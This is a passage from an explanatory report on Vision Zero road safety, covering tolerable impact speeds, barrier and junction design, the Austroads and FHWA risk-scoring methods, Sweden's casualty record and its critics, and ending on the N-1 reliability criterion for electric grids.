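| Car and pedestrian | 30 + 0 = 30 km/h | 30 + 10 = 40 km/h | 0 + 40 = 40 km/h with a clear view, otherwise 5–7 km/h |
| Side impact between cars | 50 + 0 = 50 km/h | 55 + 15 = 70 km/h | 60 + 0 = 60 km/h |
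| Head-on between cars | 70 + 0 = 70 km/h | 60 + 20 = 80 km/h | 60 + 20 = 80 km/h |

The safe vehicle speed around pedestrians changed between 1999 and 2023, although people's tolerance to injury stayed about the same. It rose to 40 km/h because engineers expected cars to brake automatically. On streets where pedestrians can be hidden from view, it fell to walking pace because Rizzi and colleagues no longer accepted any collision with a pedestrian.

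Truong and colleagues show that the tolerable speed depends heavily on how harm is defined. They accept a 10% risk of a MAIS3+ injury (serious or worse) for an interim system in 2030, but the same risk of a MAIS2+ injury (moderate or worse) for a final system in 2050. This change lowers the tolerable impact speed from 50 to 25 km/h in a head-on crash and from 60 to 40 km/h in a side impact. The speed at pedestrian crossings falls from 30 to 10 km/h.

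The Swedish 80 km/h limit is just as sensitive. Lubbe and colleagues added 20 km/h for braking to a cautious estimate of about 60 km/h for a 10% risk of MAIS3+ injury. Their central estimate for head-on crashes would have given 75 + 20 = 95 km/h, and protecting people from moderate injuries as well would have given 25 + 20 = 45 km/h. The 80 km/h result is also a weak independent check on the 2023 proposal, because the 20 km/h came from that paper and Lubbe is an author of both.

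Researchers also disagree about whom the system should protect. Eugensson and colleagues thought it neither logical nor realistic to aim for zero deaths among people who deliberately commit serious violations, and were unsure how to treat people who don't wear a seat belt. Truong and colleagues want the final system to protect people even when they take risks on purpose. They therefore prefer an interlock, which stops the car from moving until everyone is belted, over a reminder that the driver can ignore. They found no safe way to include motorcyclists in the final system, because no available device can guarantee that a rider wears a helmet.

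The Road Safety Foundation's expert panel was more cautious about technology in 2025. It did not count on automatic braking and assumed that cars crash at their travelling speed. In one Australian study the foundation cites, only about half of drivers braked before the crash. The panel also allowed for the lighter of two cars, whose delta-v can be up to 20% higher than in a crash between cars of equal mass. It recommended at most 30 mph (48 km/h) where cars can collide head-on, and 20 mph (32 km/h) where they share the road with heavy goods vehicles or pedestrians.

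The panel rounded even these speeds up. After the adjustment for mass, four of the five studies it used for head-on crashes pointed to less than 30 mph. For pedestrians, the evidence pointed to slightly less than 20 mph, and the panel chose 20 to avoid implying too much precision. It recommended 10 mph around schools and hospitals.

The gap between 48 and 80 km/h comes from the vehicles each group had in mind. The British panel was setting speeds for the cars on the road now, and the Swedish group for a fleet that may exist by 2050. Johan Strandroth belonged to the British panel and co-wrote the 2023 Swedish paper, so the gap does not reflect a disagreement about what the human body can tolerate. The Road Safety Foundation doubts that safe speeds can rise much before 2050, partly because heavier vehicles may cancel out some of the gains from better brakes.

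## How roads are designed and assessed without waiting for crashes

When traffic moves faster than a road's layout can safely support, the authority can lower the speed or change the layout. Common remedies are a barrier between opposing lanes, a roundabout, a separate path for pedestrians or cyclists, and a 30 km/h limit. These remedies deal with crash energy in different ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

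### What the main designs do to a crash

A 2+1 road has three lanes. The middle lane serves each direction in turn so that everyone can overtake, and a barrier, often of steel cable, separates the two directions. The barrier prevents head-on crashes and makes drifting out of the lane less dangerous. A car that hits the barrier at 90 km/h and a 10-degree angle is moving toward it at only 16 km/h, and that sideways motion accounts for about 3% of the car's kinetic energy. The cables stretch as they absorb that energy, and the car keeps most of its forward speed.

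Sweden tried this first on its wide undivided roads. *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers*, the final report by VTI, Sweden's road research institute, covers about 3,700 km of these roads, which had almost 100 deaths a year in the 1990s, nearly a quarter of the deaths on the national road network. The first trial began in summer 1998 on a stretch with many fatal crashes and met considerable scepticism, according to Trafikverket's *Median Barriers*.

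The International Road Assessment Programme (iRAP) quotes a before-and-after study by Vadeby (2016), in which the number of people killed or seriously injured on Swedish 2+1 roads fell by 50%. Cars hit the cables often, but usually nobody is hurt. Trafikverket (2019) reports that motorcyclists' risk of death or serious injury also fell, by 40–50%, even though a cable does little to cushion a rider.

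If an authority rebuilds its deadliest stretches first, their records will improve somewhat through regression to the mean, so a study that corrects for this is more reliable. *An Empirical Bayes before-after evaluation of road safety effects* (Elvik, Ulstein and colleagues, 2017) examines a two-lane Norwegian road that the authority rebuilt as a divided four-lane motorway. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell from 71 in 1996–2002 to 11 in 2009–2015, a drop of 85%. Empirical Bayes compares the later count with the number expected without the rebuilding, which is estimated from the road's own record and the record expected of similar roads. After allowing for chance and for the long-term decline in casualties, Elvik and colleagues put the reduction at 75%. They describe the effect on injury accidents as small, which is consistent with a design that makes crashes milder more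 than it prevents them. The reduction can't all be attributed to the barrier, though, because a motorway has other advantages over a two-lane road.

Roundabouts work by slowing drivers and changing the angle at which cars meet. PIARC's *Safe System Elements & Application*, part of the World Road Association's safety manual, cites an Australian finding that well-designed roundabouts cut deaths by up to 80%. "Up to" suggests a best case, so an average roundabout probably reduces deaths by less.

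A separate path keeps pedestrians and cyclists away from cars along the road, but they still meet cars wherever the path crosses it. A bridge or underpass removes that conflict too, and PIARC puts the reduction in injury crashes at 85%. It works only if people use it, and a long detour tempts them to cross the road instead.

Where cars and pedestrians have to share a street, the remaining option is to reduce crash energy. A car at 30 km/h has 44% less kinetic energy than the same car at 40. Finland lowered limits on many urban streets in 2004, and researchers compared crashes in 1998–2003 with those in 2005–2009, using streets with unchanged limits as a control. PIARC reports that injury crashes fell by 9% relative to the control streets. Where the limit went from 40 to 30 km/h, injury crashes fell by 21% and pedestrian injury crashes by 19%. These figures count injuries of every severity,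 so they may understate the benefit, because lower speeds should prevent a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones.

### Scoring the road instead of counting crashes

These studies show what a design achieves once it is built. To decide where to build next, an authority can inspect its roads for the conditions that make crashes severe. iRAP does this across whole networks. Inspectors record features such as lane width, roadside hazards, junction type and traffic speed for every 100 metres of road. A formula combines the likelihood and severity of each type of crash into a rating from one star, the most dangerous, to five. Roads are rated separately for car occupants, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians, so a fast road with good barriers and no pavement can have four stars for car occupants and one for pedestrians. FHWA's *Systemwide Risk Assessment How To Guide* (2024) describes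 a similar exercise for American agencies as a counterpart to searching for crash clusters.

For single projects, Australian and New Zealand engineers can use a simpler method from Austroads, the association of the two countries' road agencies. Turner, Jurewicz and colleagues, in *Safe System Assessment Framework* (2016), divide severe crashes into seven types and have a team of engineers score each type from 0 to 4 on three questions:

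- **Exposure:** how many people could be in such a crash? (Here the word refers to traffic, not to the force that reaches a person.) Fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day scores 1, and more than 10,000 scores 4.
- **Likelihood:** how easily could an ordinary mistake cause one?
- **Severity:** how likely is it that the crash would kill or seriously injure someone? Engineers can check the expected impact speed against the tolerable speed for that type of crash.

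The team multiplies the three scores for each crash type, which gives at most 64, and adds the seven results for a total out of 448, where lower is better. If any of the three scores is zero, the result for that crash type is zero. A barrier that makes head-on crashes practically impossible therefore brings the head-on result to zero, however fast or busy the road is.

Turner and colleagues worked through a real T-junction in Melbourne, where Terrara Road meets the Burwood Highway. The highway has an 80 km/h limit and carries more than 10,000 vehicles a day, and there is a retirement village nearby. Originally, drivers turning across the highway had to judge a gap in the traffic for themselves. The exposure score for intersection crashes is therefore 4. The crash type scored 48 in total, so the other two scores must have been a 3 and a 4. The team repeated this for the other six crash types,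 then for the traffic lights that the state later installed, and finally for a hypothetical design that closes the gap in the median so that drivers can only turn left. (Australians drive on the left, so a left turn does not cross oncoming traffic.)

| Crash type | Original junction | With traffic lights | Median closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Head-on | 12 | 0 | 0 |
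| Intersection | 48 | 24 | 3 |
| Other, such as rear-end | 36 | 32 | 18 |
| Pedestrian | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Cyclist | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Motorcyclist | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| **Total out of 448** | **176** | **128** | **85** |

The state had installed the lights as a black-spot treatment because many drivers crashed while turning into Terrara Road. The lights halved the intersection score, but closing the median would nearly eliminate it. The lights would still be better for pedestrians, which can't be seen from the total score alone. The total also excludes the added risk at the next junction, where drivers would turn right if the median were closed. Turner and colleagues expect little harm from this because there are good junctions on either side.

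None of the three designs comes close to zero, and running off the road remains a problem in all of them. The framework's top remedies for this crash type are flexible barriers, very wide and flat roadsides, and very low speeds. Rumble strips and better signs rank lower because they make a crash less likely but no less severe. When the best remedy is too expensive, the framework recommends a cheaper one that prepares the road for it. For example, an authority might paint a wide median now and leave enough room to add a cable barrier later.

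Turner and colleagues warn that a score twice as high does not mean twice the risk, and that all crash types have equal weight. They also advise against comparing sites, because two teams may score the same road differently. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads likewise warns, in webinar slides, against comparing scores between projects. The method can help an authority choose between designs for one junction, but not decide which junctions to fix first, the purpose crash counts were meant to serve.

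### Calculating the energy at a junction

American engineers have a method that replaces some of this judgement with physics. FHWA's *A Safe System-Based Framework and Analytical Methodology for Assessing Intersections* starts by marking every conflict point, a place where the paths of two road users cross, merge or separate. At each point where vehicles meet, the engineer assumes typical speeds for both (S₁ and S₂) and an angle between them (φ). For two cars of equal mass that do not bounce apart,

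delta-v = ½ √(S₁² + S₂² − 2S₁S₂ cos φ)

An angle of 0° means that both cars are moving in the same direction, and 180° means head-on. The chance that someone in one of the cars is killed or seriously injured (MAIS3+) is then

P = (delta-v / 67.29)^3.79

with delta-v in miles per hour. Combining the two cars gives the chance that the crash seriously injures at least one person. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve that depends only on the speed of the vehicle.

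The table applies these formulas to a 45 mph (72 km/h) main road, using the method's default speeds. FHWA works through every row except the right-angle crash, which follows from the same formula.

| Conflict | Speeds | Angle | Delta-v | Chance of serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights: car turns left across oncoming traffic from the side road | 24 and 40 km/h | 230° | 29 km/h | 1.4% |
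| Traffic lights: cars cross at right angles | 72 and 40 km/h | 90° | 41 km/h | 5.2% |
| Roundabout: paths cross | 48 and 32 km/h | 60° | 21 km/h | 0.4% |
| Roundabout: car entering hits a pedestrian | 32 km/h | – | – | 20% |
| Main road: car hits a pedestrian | 72 km/h | – | – | 85% |

The cars in the roundabout crash are going faster than those in the left-turn crash, but the risk is less than a third as high because the roundabout cars are moving in roughly the same direction. The roundabout reduces the risk about twelvefold compared with the right-angle crash. It protects pedestrians much less, and they still face a 20% risk from a car at the entry.

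The method then estimates how often such crashes might happen. It multiplies the two daily traffic flows at each conflict point and adjusts for the difficulty of the manoeuvre, based on the number of lanes to cross, the speed of the other traffic and the type of control. It combines everything into a score from 0 to 100, this time with 100 as the safest. If 1,200 pedestrians a day cross the path of 8,750 vehicles travelling at 72 km/h, that one conflict point would lower an otherwise perfect score to about 85, before any adjustment for difficulty.

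Past crash studies suggest that traffic lights with fully separate green phases remove about 99% of the conflict between two streams of traffic. In its examples, FHWA counts only about half of that reduction, because the lights work only if drivers obey them. This discount follows from the Safe System premise that people make mistakes, but its size is a judgement that has a large effect on the result, and FHWA allows agencies to change it.

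Another weakness is that the injury curve comes from American crashes between 1982 and 1991 and averages over people with and without seat belts. Belted occupants of modern cars should therefore do better than it predicts. This error matters less when comparing two layouts, because it affects both, but it makes the percentages themselves unreliable.

### Do the scores predict severe crashes?

Nobody can yet say how well the Austroads or FHWA scores predict severe crashes. Turner and Jurewicz (2016), in *Development and use of the Austroads Safe System Assessment Framework*, state that engineers cannot link the results to actual crash rates. FHWA informally compared its scores for three example projects with the output of crash-prediction models, and concluded that proper validation was not yet possible. The existing models largely ignore turning traffic, speeds and pedestrian numbers, which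 strongly affect the score. Police and doctors also define a serious injury differently. FHWA's 2021 summary of the method still listed validation as future work, and FHWA (2024) describes its tool as "principles-based, not crash-based".

Researchers could test the scoring method directly by scoring several hundred junctions and then counting the severe crashes at each over the following years. If each junction had 0.1 severe crashes a year, 500 junctions would have about 250 in five years, which should be enough to show whether junctions with bad scores have more of them. This test would still need crash records, but if the method passed, it could be used to assess other junctions without waiting for crashes at each one.

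Until then, the tools are most credible when their scores favor removing a crash type altogether. Before-and-after studies independently support doing so, and the case for it does not depend on guessing how often people make mistakes. The scores are much weaker evidence for choosing between two partial measures, such as better signs and a slightly lower speed limit.

### Can engineers add up the protection?

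A more ambitious method would put every protective measure on one scale. Grembek (2022), in *Developing a Framework to Combine the Different Protective Features of a Safe System*, tried to do this for the whole series of buffers, from brakes to seat belts. He concluded that kinetic energy is the right common measure, but judged it impractical to add up how much energy each element can control. He still thinks looking at the energy in the whole system is worthwhile, because it may reveal protective strategies that engineers have overlooked.

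The braking calculations for safe speeds suggest that the sum is so difficult because the energy that brakes remove varies between crashes. Brakes remove a lot if the driver reacts two seconds before impact on a dry road, and none if the driver never reacts. A wide shoulder helps only if the car swerves towards it. The Swedish proposals allow 20 km/h for braking, which fits one well-defined head-on crash but not necessarily others.

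In August 2026 the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), an American professional body, published a technical brief called *The Utility of Measuring Kinetic Energy in Evaluating Roadway Safety Risks*. *Looking at Street Safety Through the Lens of Kinetic Energy* (2026), a notice from the consultancy Fehr & Peers, describes the brief as a collection of methods for single junctions, longer corridors and regional networks. Like the Austroads framework, the brief uses exposure, likelihood and severity. Fehr & Peers is also developing its own tool, which combines traffic volume, vehicle mass and speed to show where traffic is too intense for its surroundings.

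The calculation has to include a road's surroundings. A busy motorway carries far more kinetic energy than a shopping street, so it would look more dangerous on a map of energy alone, but its barriers and separate carriageways keep most of that energy away from people.

### Learning from near misses

Counting near misses is a compromise between counting crashes and relying on tolerance limits. Near misses reflect how people drive at the actual site, and they are much more common than crashes. If the events are independent, a count of 4 crashes has a standard error of √4 = 2, or 50%, while a count of 400 near misses has a standard error of 20, or 5%. An engineer could count 400 near misses from a few weeks of video instead of waiting years for crashes.

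The usual measure of a near miss is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that measures like this are good for ranking situations by danger but unreliable for estimating the risk of a crash. Researchers disagree about which values indicate danger, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. Counting many near misses gives a precise estimate of how often they happen, but converting that into a number of crashes requires a ratio of crashes to near misses, which varies from place to place. Some researchers use extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the closest near misses to crashes. Li and colleagues object that this relies on hard-to-check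 assumptions about rare events.

Time-to-collision also doesn't measure how severe an injury would be, since it can be one second at walking pace or at 80 km/h. Tolerance limits can be used to estimate that severity. Suppose a camera records a car that brakes from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² and stops two metres short of a pedestrian. If the driver had braked half a second later, the car would have travelled 6.9 metres further before slowing down, and would still have needed 4.9 metres to stop when it reached the pedestrian. It would have hit the pedestrian at √(2 × 8 × 4.9) = 8.9 m/s, or about 32 km/h. On the FHWA curve, an impact at that speed carries a 20% risk of serious injury or death.

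Li and colleagues want to do this systematically, by using simulators to vary recorded near misses and work out which small changes would have caused a crash. Their paper is a research agenda, and they acknowledge that existing simulators reproduce everyday traffic well but rarely generate the combinations behind fatal crashes, such as a slippery road, poor visibility and a driver who brakes late. In the example above, the physics is simple and the injury curve gives a usable estimate of the harm. It is harder to estimate how often a driver would have braked half a second later, and simulated drivers do not yet make the full range of human mistakes.

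## What Vision Zero has achieved, what it costs and what its critics say

Road deaths in Sweden have fallen by more than 60% since parliament adopted Vision Zero, though little of the fall came in the first ten years.

| Year | Road deaths | Interim target |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 541 | – |
| 2007 | 471 | at most 270 |
| 2020 | 204 | at most 220 |
| 2025 | 203 | – |
| 2030 | – | at most 133 |

Sweden missed its first target by about 200 deaths and met the second in a pandemic year. According to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), road deaths in 2025 were the lowest since the Second World War. The comparison with 1997 slightly overstates the fall, because the count has systematically excluded suicides only since 2010. Trafikverket counted 21 suicides in 2024, and adding the same number to the 2025 figure would reduce the fall from 62% to 59%.

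Sweden's 2030 target is to halve road deaths from their 2017–2019 average. Deaths have fallen by less than 4% a year since that baseline, and would now have to fall by about 8% a year to reach the target. *GNS möte nr 2 2026* (Mörk, 2026), the minutes of a meeting of Swedish road safety bodies, records that the country is off course and that rebuilding at the necessary pace is hard in practice.

Serious injuries are a bigger problem. Sweden wants to cut them by 25% by 2030, but Mörk gives an estimate of about 5,000 for 2025, up 5% in a year. That excludes about 2,700 pedestrians who were badly hurt in falls. More than half of the 5,000 were cyclists, and about 80% of cyclists' crashes involve nobody else. Better reporting may explain part of the longer-term rise, because hospitals have only had to report these injuries since 2021.

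Sweden still compares well with its neighbours. Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe's sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026) gives the European Commission's final figures: 19 deaths per million people in Sweden and Norway, 24 in Denmark, and 34 in Finland, Germany and the Netherlands. The average for the EU and a few neighbouring countries was 43. The Dutch figure is evidence against crediting Sweden's low rate to the policy alone, because the Netherlands adopted a similar approach five years before Sweden.

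Sweden's low level of road deaths is more distinctive than its rate of decline. Germany's road deaths fell 67%, from 8,549 in 1997 to about 2,800 in 2025, even though parts of its motorway network have no speed limit. Finland's fell 59%, from 438 to 180. Sweden started from a much lower rate than either, about 61 deaths per million against Germany's 104, and had probably already taken some of the easier steps.

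### Why the cause of the fall is hard to establish

Safer cars account for a lot of the fall in deaths. Mörk summarises a presentation by Anders Kullgren of the insurer Folksam, who estimates that better crash protection has cut the risk of death by 85% since the 1980s. People in Germany and Finland bought much the same cars, which may be why deaths fell so far there too.

But the cars improved partly because of Swedish road safety work. In the mid-1990s, only 40% of the car occupants killed in Sweden were wearing a seat belt. *Revisiting What Sweden Means by Vision Zero* (Eveby and Håkansson, 2024) describes how officials, researchers, insurers and carmakers then wrote a specification for a seat belt reminder, which Euro NCAP later included in its ratings. A 2008 study found belt use of 97.5% in cars with reminders and 85.8% in cars without. Because carmakers sold these cars across Europe,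 a comparison between Sweden and Germany understates what Sweden achieved.

The earlier figures for Sweden's wide undivided roads allow a rough estimate of road design's share. These roads had almost 100 deaths a year in the 1990s, and cable barriers cut deaths and serious injuries by about half. If the authority had put barriers on all of them and deaths had also halved, there would have been about 50 fewer deaths a year, or 15% of the total fall of 338. The true share could be higher, since barriers probably reduce deaths by a larger proportion than serious injuries, or lower, because safer cars would have saved some of the same people.

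The effect of enforcement is even less certain. Eveby and Håkansson report that fewer than 5% of vehicles exceed the limit at Sweden's speed cameras, but that is weak evidence about speeds between cameras. Swedes drive more than they did in 1997, so traffic volume tended to increase deaths over the period as a whole. It may have helped reduce them for a few years after 2008, since road deaths tend to fall in a recession.

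Mörk notes that deaths in cars have fallen sharply, while deaths among cyclists have not changed in fifteen years. Better emergency care would have helped both groups, so it probably isn't the main reason car deaths fell. Crumple zones and median barriers benefit people inside cars, but it is hard to say which did more, because they protect the same people in the same crashes.

SWOV's *Safe system approach* (2022) cites Sweden and the Netherlands as evidence that the approach can cut deaths by 30–50%. Germany's record is a reason not to attribute that reduction to the policy. In *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, Elvik and Nævestad (2023) conclude more cautiously that road safety in Norway has very likely improved more than it would have without the approach. They call a causal interpretation plausible but open to dispute.

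### Helsinki and the American cities

Nobody died in traffic in Helsinki between July 2024 and July 2025. TfL's *Achieving Vision Zero*, a case study that Helsinki's transport authority supplied to London's, traces the result to 1987, when the city introduced a 40 km/h limit. The city lowered the limit to 30 km/h on some streets in 1992 and on many more in 2004 and 2019. After the 2004 change, the number of pedestrians injured on inner-city streets with the new limit fell by 31%. Injury crashes across the city fell by 29% between 2015–2018 and 2020–2023, but Helsinki's authority warns that the pandemic and a change in the statistics contributed to that fall.

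Helsinki backs up its speed limits with physical traffic calming where the limit is 30 km/h or less, and with 60 fixed camera sites on faster streets. Heinz (2025), in *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning*, adds that the city wants more people to use public transport and still looks for accident black spots.

A city can go a year without deaths even if the risk is not zero. Helsinki had four deaths in 2024, all by early July. If its long-run average were four a year, the probability of a year with none would be e^(−4), or about 2%. With an average of one a year, it would be 37%. Helsinki's year without deaths is therefore good evidence that its average is now low, but the city should still expect some deaths in future. Vision Zero is also meant to prevent serious injuries, and Helsinki had at least 20 of them in 2019, a year in which no pedestrian or cyclist died.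 Heinz credits Oslo with zero deaths in 2019, but that figure covers only people walking and cycling, and a driver died there that year.

New York became the first American city to adopt Vision Zero in 2014, and many others followed. Los Angeles joined in 2015 and aimed to end road deaths by 2025, but they rose from 186 in 2015 to more than 300 in 2022. Deaths across the United States rose by about 20% over the same years, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the city's policy, but deaths rose much faster in Los Angeles than nationally.

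The American programmes changed the speed of traffic less. New York lowered its default limit in 2014, but only to 25 mph (40 km/h), and many American cities have wide main roads where people drive past pedestrians much faster than that. Critics also object to how much the programmes relied on the police. In 2017, New York's police confiscated 923 electric bikes, mostly from immigrant delivery workers, although there was little evidence that these riders were seriously hurting anyone. In Portland, the community groups the city consulted opposed higher fines because they feared racial profiling. A fine may make one driver more careful, but unlike a narrower street or a raised crossing, it doesn't reduce the force of the next crash.

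### Is it rational to aim for zero?

Täby municipality and the county council of Jämtland called Vision Zero's goal unrealistic when the government consulted them in the 1990s. In 2005, VTI interviewed 20 local politicians responsible for road safety, and most thought Vision Zero important but unrealistic. Management textbooks recommend achievable goals because people tend to give up on hopeless ones. Critics of similar "zero harm" policies in mining and construction argue that an impossible target makes workers cynical.

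Defenders reply that a goal can be useful if people can get closer to it, even if they never reach it. The police don't aim for an economically optimal number of killings, and nobody considers that irrational. Psychologists have found that harder goals usually produce more effort, until people are so far from the goal that they become discouraged. Interim targets are a way to prevent this. Sweden missed its first interim target badly and carried on, so the discouragement that critics predicted doesn't seem to have happened.

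The critics may still be right that zero is out of reach with known methods. Elvik, in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, defined full compliance with those principles for speed limits, roads, maintenance, vehicles and road users. He estimated that full compliance would cut deaths in Norway by 50–70%. He calls this estimate conservative, but it still leaves a substantial number of deaths. The goal of zero gives the authority a direction, but the authority still has to decide how much to spend pursuing it.

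### Lives, money and travel time

Under cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worthwhile if its benefits, including a money value for each life saved, exceed its costs. Vision Zero rejects this test. Elvik argued in 1999 that rejecting it could increase total deaths, because eliminating one cause of death might be so expensive that it makes a country poorer, and people in poorer countries tend to die younger. The link from spending to deaths is weak, because money spent on a barrier is also income for the people who build it, and nobody knows how many deaths a given loss of income causes.

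A simpler version of the argument doesn't need that step. Suppose an authority has 100 million kronor. Barriers on one road would save a life for every 20 million spent, and rebuilding junctions on another would save one for every 50 million. The whole budget would therefore save five people if spent on barriers, or two if spent on junctions. An authority that only asks which roads exceed the tolerance limit has no reason to choose the barriers. In 2003, Elvik concluded that Norway and Sweden were both setting priorities inefficiently and could improve safety more by using cost-benefit analysis.

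Vision Zero is compatible with part of this criticism. Tingvall wrote in 1997 that an opportunity to save lives must always be taken, unless a more cost-effective measure would give the same safety benefit. An authority can therefore compare costs per life saved and start with the barriers, but it can't decide that the junctions are not worth fixing at all. In practice, the junctions stay unfixed for as long as the budget doesn't cover them. If the money runs out once the authority has funded every measure costing less than 50 million kronor per life saved, it has in effect set a price on a life for that year. Defenders accept such compromises as temporary, whereas a cost-benefit analyst would regard the result as the right amount of safety. Elvik's later work supports the Safe System as a way to save lives, but it doesn't settle whether the last, most expensive measures are worth their cost.

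Lower speeds also make trips longer. In *Can Roadway Accidents be Eliminated without Compromising Traffic Throughput?*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, object that going from 50 to 30 km/h adds 66% to travel time. This is true for a car that always drives at the limit, since a kilometre takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h and 120 seconds at 30, but cars in cities rarely do. A 5 km trip with 4 minutes of waiting at junctions takes 10 minutes at 50 km/h. If the whole route drops to 30 km/h, the trip takes 14 minutes, or 40% longer. If only 2 km of side streets drop to 30 km/h, it takes 11.6 minutes, or 16% longer.

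Throughput, the number of cars that pass a point in an hour, falls by less than speed does because slower cars can drive closer together. If each car takes up 7 metres including a small gap, and drivers also keep 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, a lane carries about 1,800 cars an hour at 50 km/h and 1,540 at 30 km/h, a fall of 14%. On many streets, traffic lights limit the flow before the lane does.

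Mobileye's alternative is to leave speeds alone and make cars brake earlier. Today's emergency braking typically starts only one or two seconds before impact. The proposed system would calculate whether the car could stop if the one ahead braked hard, and would brake gently as soon as the gap became too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that this would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. The forecast is optimistic, comes from a company that sells such equipment, and doesn't address pedestrian safety, the main reason for 30 km/h limits. A second stage, with cameras all round the car and detailed maps, would slow the car where pedestrians might be hidden, so it would also reduce speeds somewhat. Kullgren's figures suggest that automatic braking now prevents only 20–25% of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

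### Freedom and responsibility

Other critics call the policy paternalistic. Ekelund argued in 1999 that people should be free to go without a seat belt or helmet. Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher, objects less to laws than to devices such as alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. These devices take away the driver's choice to break the law and accept the consequences.

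The usual reply is that drunk or speeding drivers endanger other people, so stopping them is not paternalism. This is convincing for interlocks and speed limiters, but much less so for helmets, which protect almost nobody except the wearer. The objection also matters more as the remaining harm shifts toward riders who mainly endanger themselves. Of the 13 people killed on electric scooters in Sweden in 2019–2024, 12 had no helmet, and many seriously injured cyclists fall without hitting anyone. To prevent those injuries, Sweden can repair cycle paths and clear ice without restricting anyone, but to require helmets for adults, it would have to defend some paternalism openly.

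Ekelund also feared that drivers would become careless if the state took responsibility for their safety. There is little sign of this in general, and Vision Zero still requires drivers to follow the rules. Carelessness is more plausible with devices that do part of the driving, such as automatic braking. Pilots have become inattentive when automation handled most hazards, and drivers could too. An alcohol interlock, by contrast, only checks that the driver is sober and does none of the driving.

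Other critics think designers have too little responsibility. The Swedish government turned down a proposal to make this responsibility a legal duty, partly because the costs would have fallen on road authorities while the benefits went to everyone. Without such a duty, a lot depends on how engineers see their job. Researchers who interviewed truck trailer designers found that these engineers felt responsible for obeying traffic law and building a strong, economical trailer, but not for making traffic safer than the law required.

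### Safety as a threshold

Tingvall answers the complaints about cost and speed by arguing that safety should be a threshold. Society first decides how much force a crash may inflict on a person, and mobility can then grow freely within that limit. PIARC's *Safe System*, another chapter of its road safety manual, similarly makes safety the main factor in deciding how much mobility is sustainable. On this view, a median barrier also improves mobility because it allows a higher speed limit.

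Sweden has applied the threshold to some of its roads by capping the speed limit at 80 km/h on country roads without a median barrier, but many roads still don't meet it. More than 11,000 km of urban roads had a 50 km/h limit that Trafikverket thinks should be 30 or 40. According to Mörk's minutes, crash forces often exceed what people can tolerate on stretches without a barrier and at poorly designed junctions. Trafikanalys found that the roads where people died in 2025 most often had limits of 70 or 80 km/h.

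Sweden has mostly let people keep driving at the old speeds on these roads until they are rebuilt, so it is still trading safety for mobility. If it treated safety as a strict threshold, it would have lowered the limits on all of them at once and raised each limit again after rebuilding the road. The threshold does make the trade-off visible, because it classes as unsafe thousands of kilometres of road that a cost-benefit analysis might have judged acceptable.

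Eveby and Håkansson mention that the rule for country roads also exempts those with little traffic. A head-on collision there is just as violent as on a busy road. The exemption makes sense only if someone has weighed how rarely such collisions happen against the cost of a barrier or the time lost to slower journeys, the kind of calculation Vision Zero was supposed to replace.

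## The N-1 criterion in electric grids

Grid operators try to run the grid so that it would stay within its limits after losing any single component, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of components in service. Operators use it because they cannot leave a known weakness in place for years, as Sweden does on some of its roads. An overloaded line can help black out a region within minutes.

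### The physical limits

The heat produced in a power line rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. The metal expands as it warms, and the line sags further. A 300-metre span that hangs 8 metres lower in the middle than at the ends grows by about 29 cm if it warms by 50°C, assuming a typical expansion of 19 millionths per degree. The length of a shallow curve is roughly L + 8D²/(3L), where L is the span and D the sag, so the extra 29 cm lowers the middle of the line by 1.8 metres. The real figure is somewhat smaller, because the line contracts slightly as its tension drops. If the line sags too close to a tree, current jumps to the tree and protective equipment switches the line off.

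This heating takes minutes, so a line can briefly carry more than its normal rating. Wind and cold weather cool the line, so it can carry more current before reaching the same temperature limit, much as better grip raises the safe speed on a road.

Operators usually keep voltage within 5–10% of its intended value. When voltage is too low, some motors draw more current, which can lower the voltage further until it collapses. Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so generators disconnect to prevent this. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers it. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through the grid.

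The frequency of the alternating current, 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, shows whether generation matches demand. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down as they give up rotational energy to cover the gap. At first the frequency falls at a rate of

df/dt = f × ΔP / 2E

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and E the kinetic energy in all the spinning machines. If a 50 Hz grid with 210,000 megajoules of kinetic energy loses 1,000 MW, its frequency falls by about 0.12 Hz per second. Reserves have to respond within seconds. If they are too small, automatic relays cut off some customers before the frequency falls far enough to damage turbines.

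### Testing one loss at a time

A grid meets the N-1 criterion if the components that remain after a loss can handle the new situation without violating operational limits, according to the legal definition on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's guideline on operating transmission grids, requires operators to check this at least every 15 minutes.

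A computer first estimates the current flows and voltages from measurements across the grid. It then removes one component from the model, recalculates everything, and compares the results with the limits. It repeats this for each loss on a list of contingencies. If a loss would overload a line, the operator can redispatch, which means paying one power station to produce less and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, to produce more. If no available remedy would be enough, the grid is in an "alert state", even though nothing has exceeded a limit yet. The test resembles a Safe System assessment more than a crash count because a grid can fail it before anything goes wrong.

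Suppose three identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 MW, bring power to a city.

| Total flow | Load on each line | Load on each line after losing one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 67 MW | 100 MW |
| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW |
| 300 MW | 100 MW | 150 MW |

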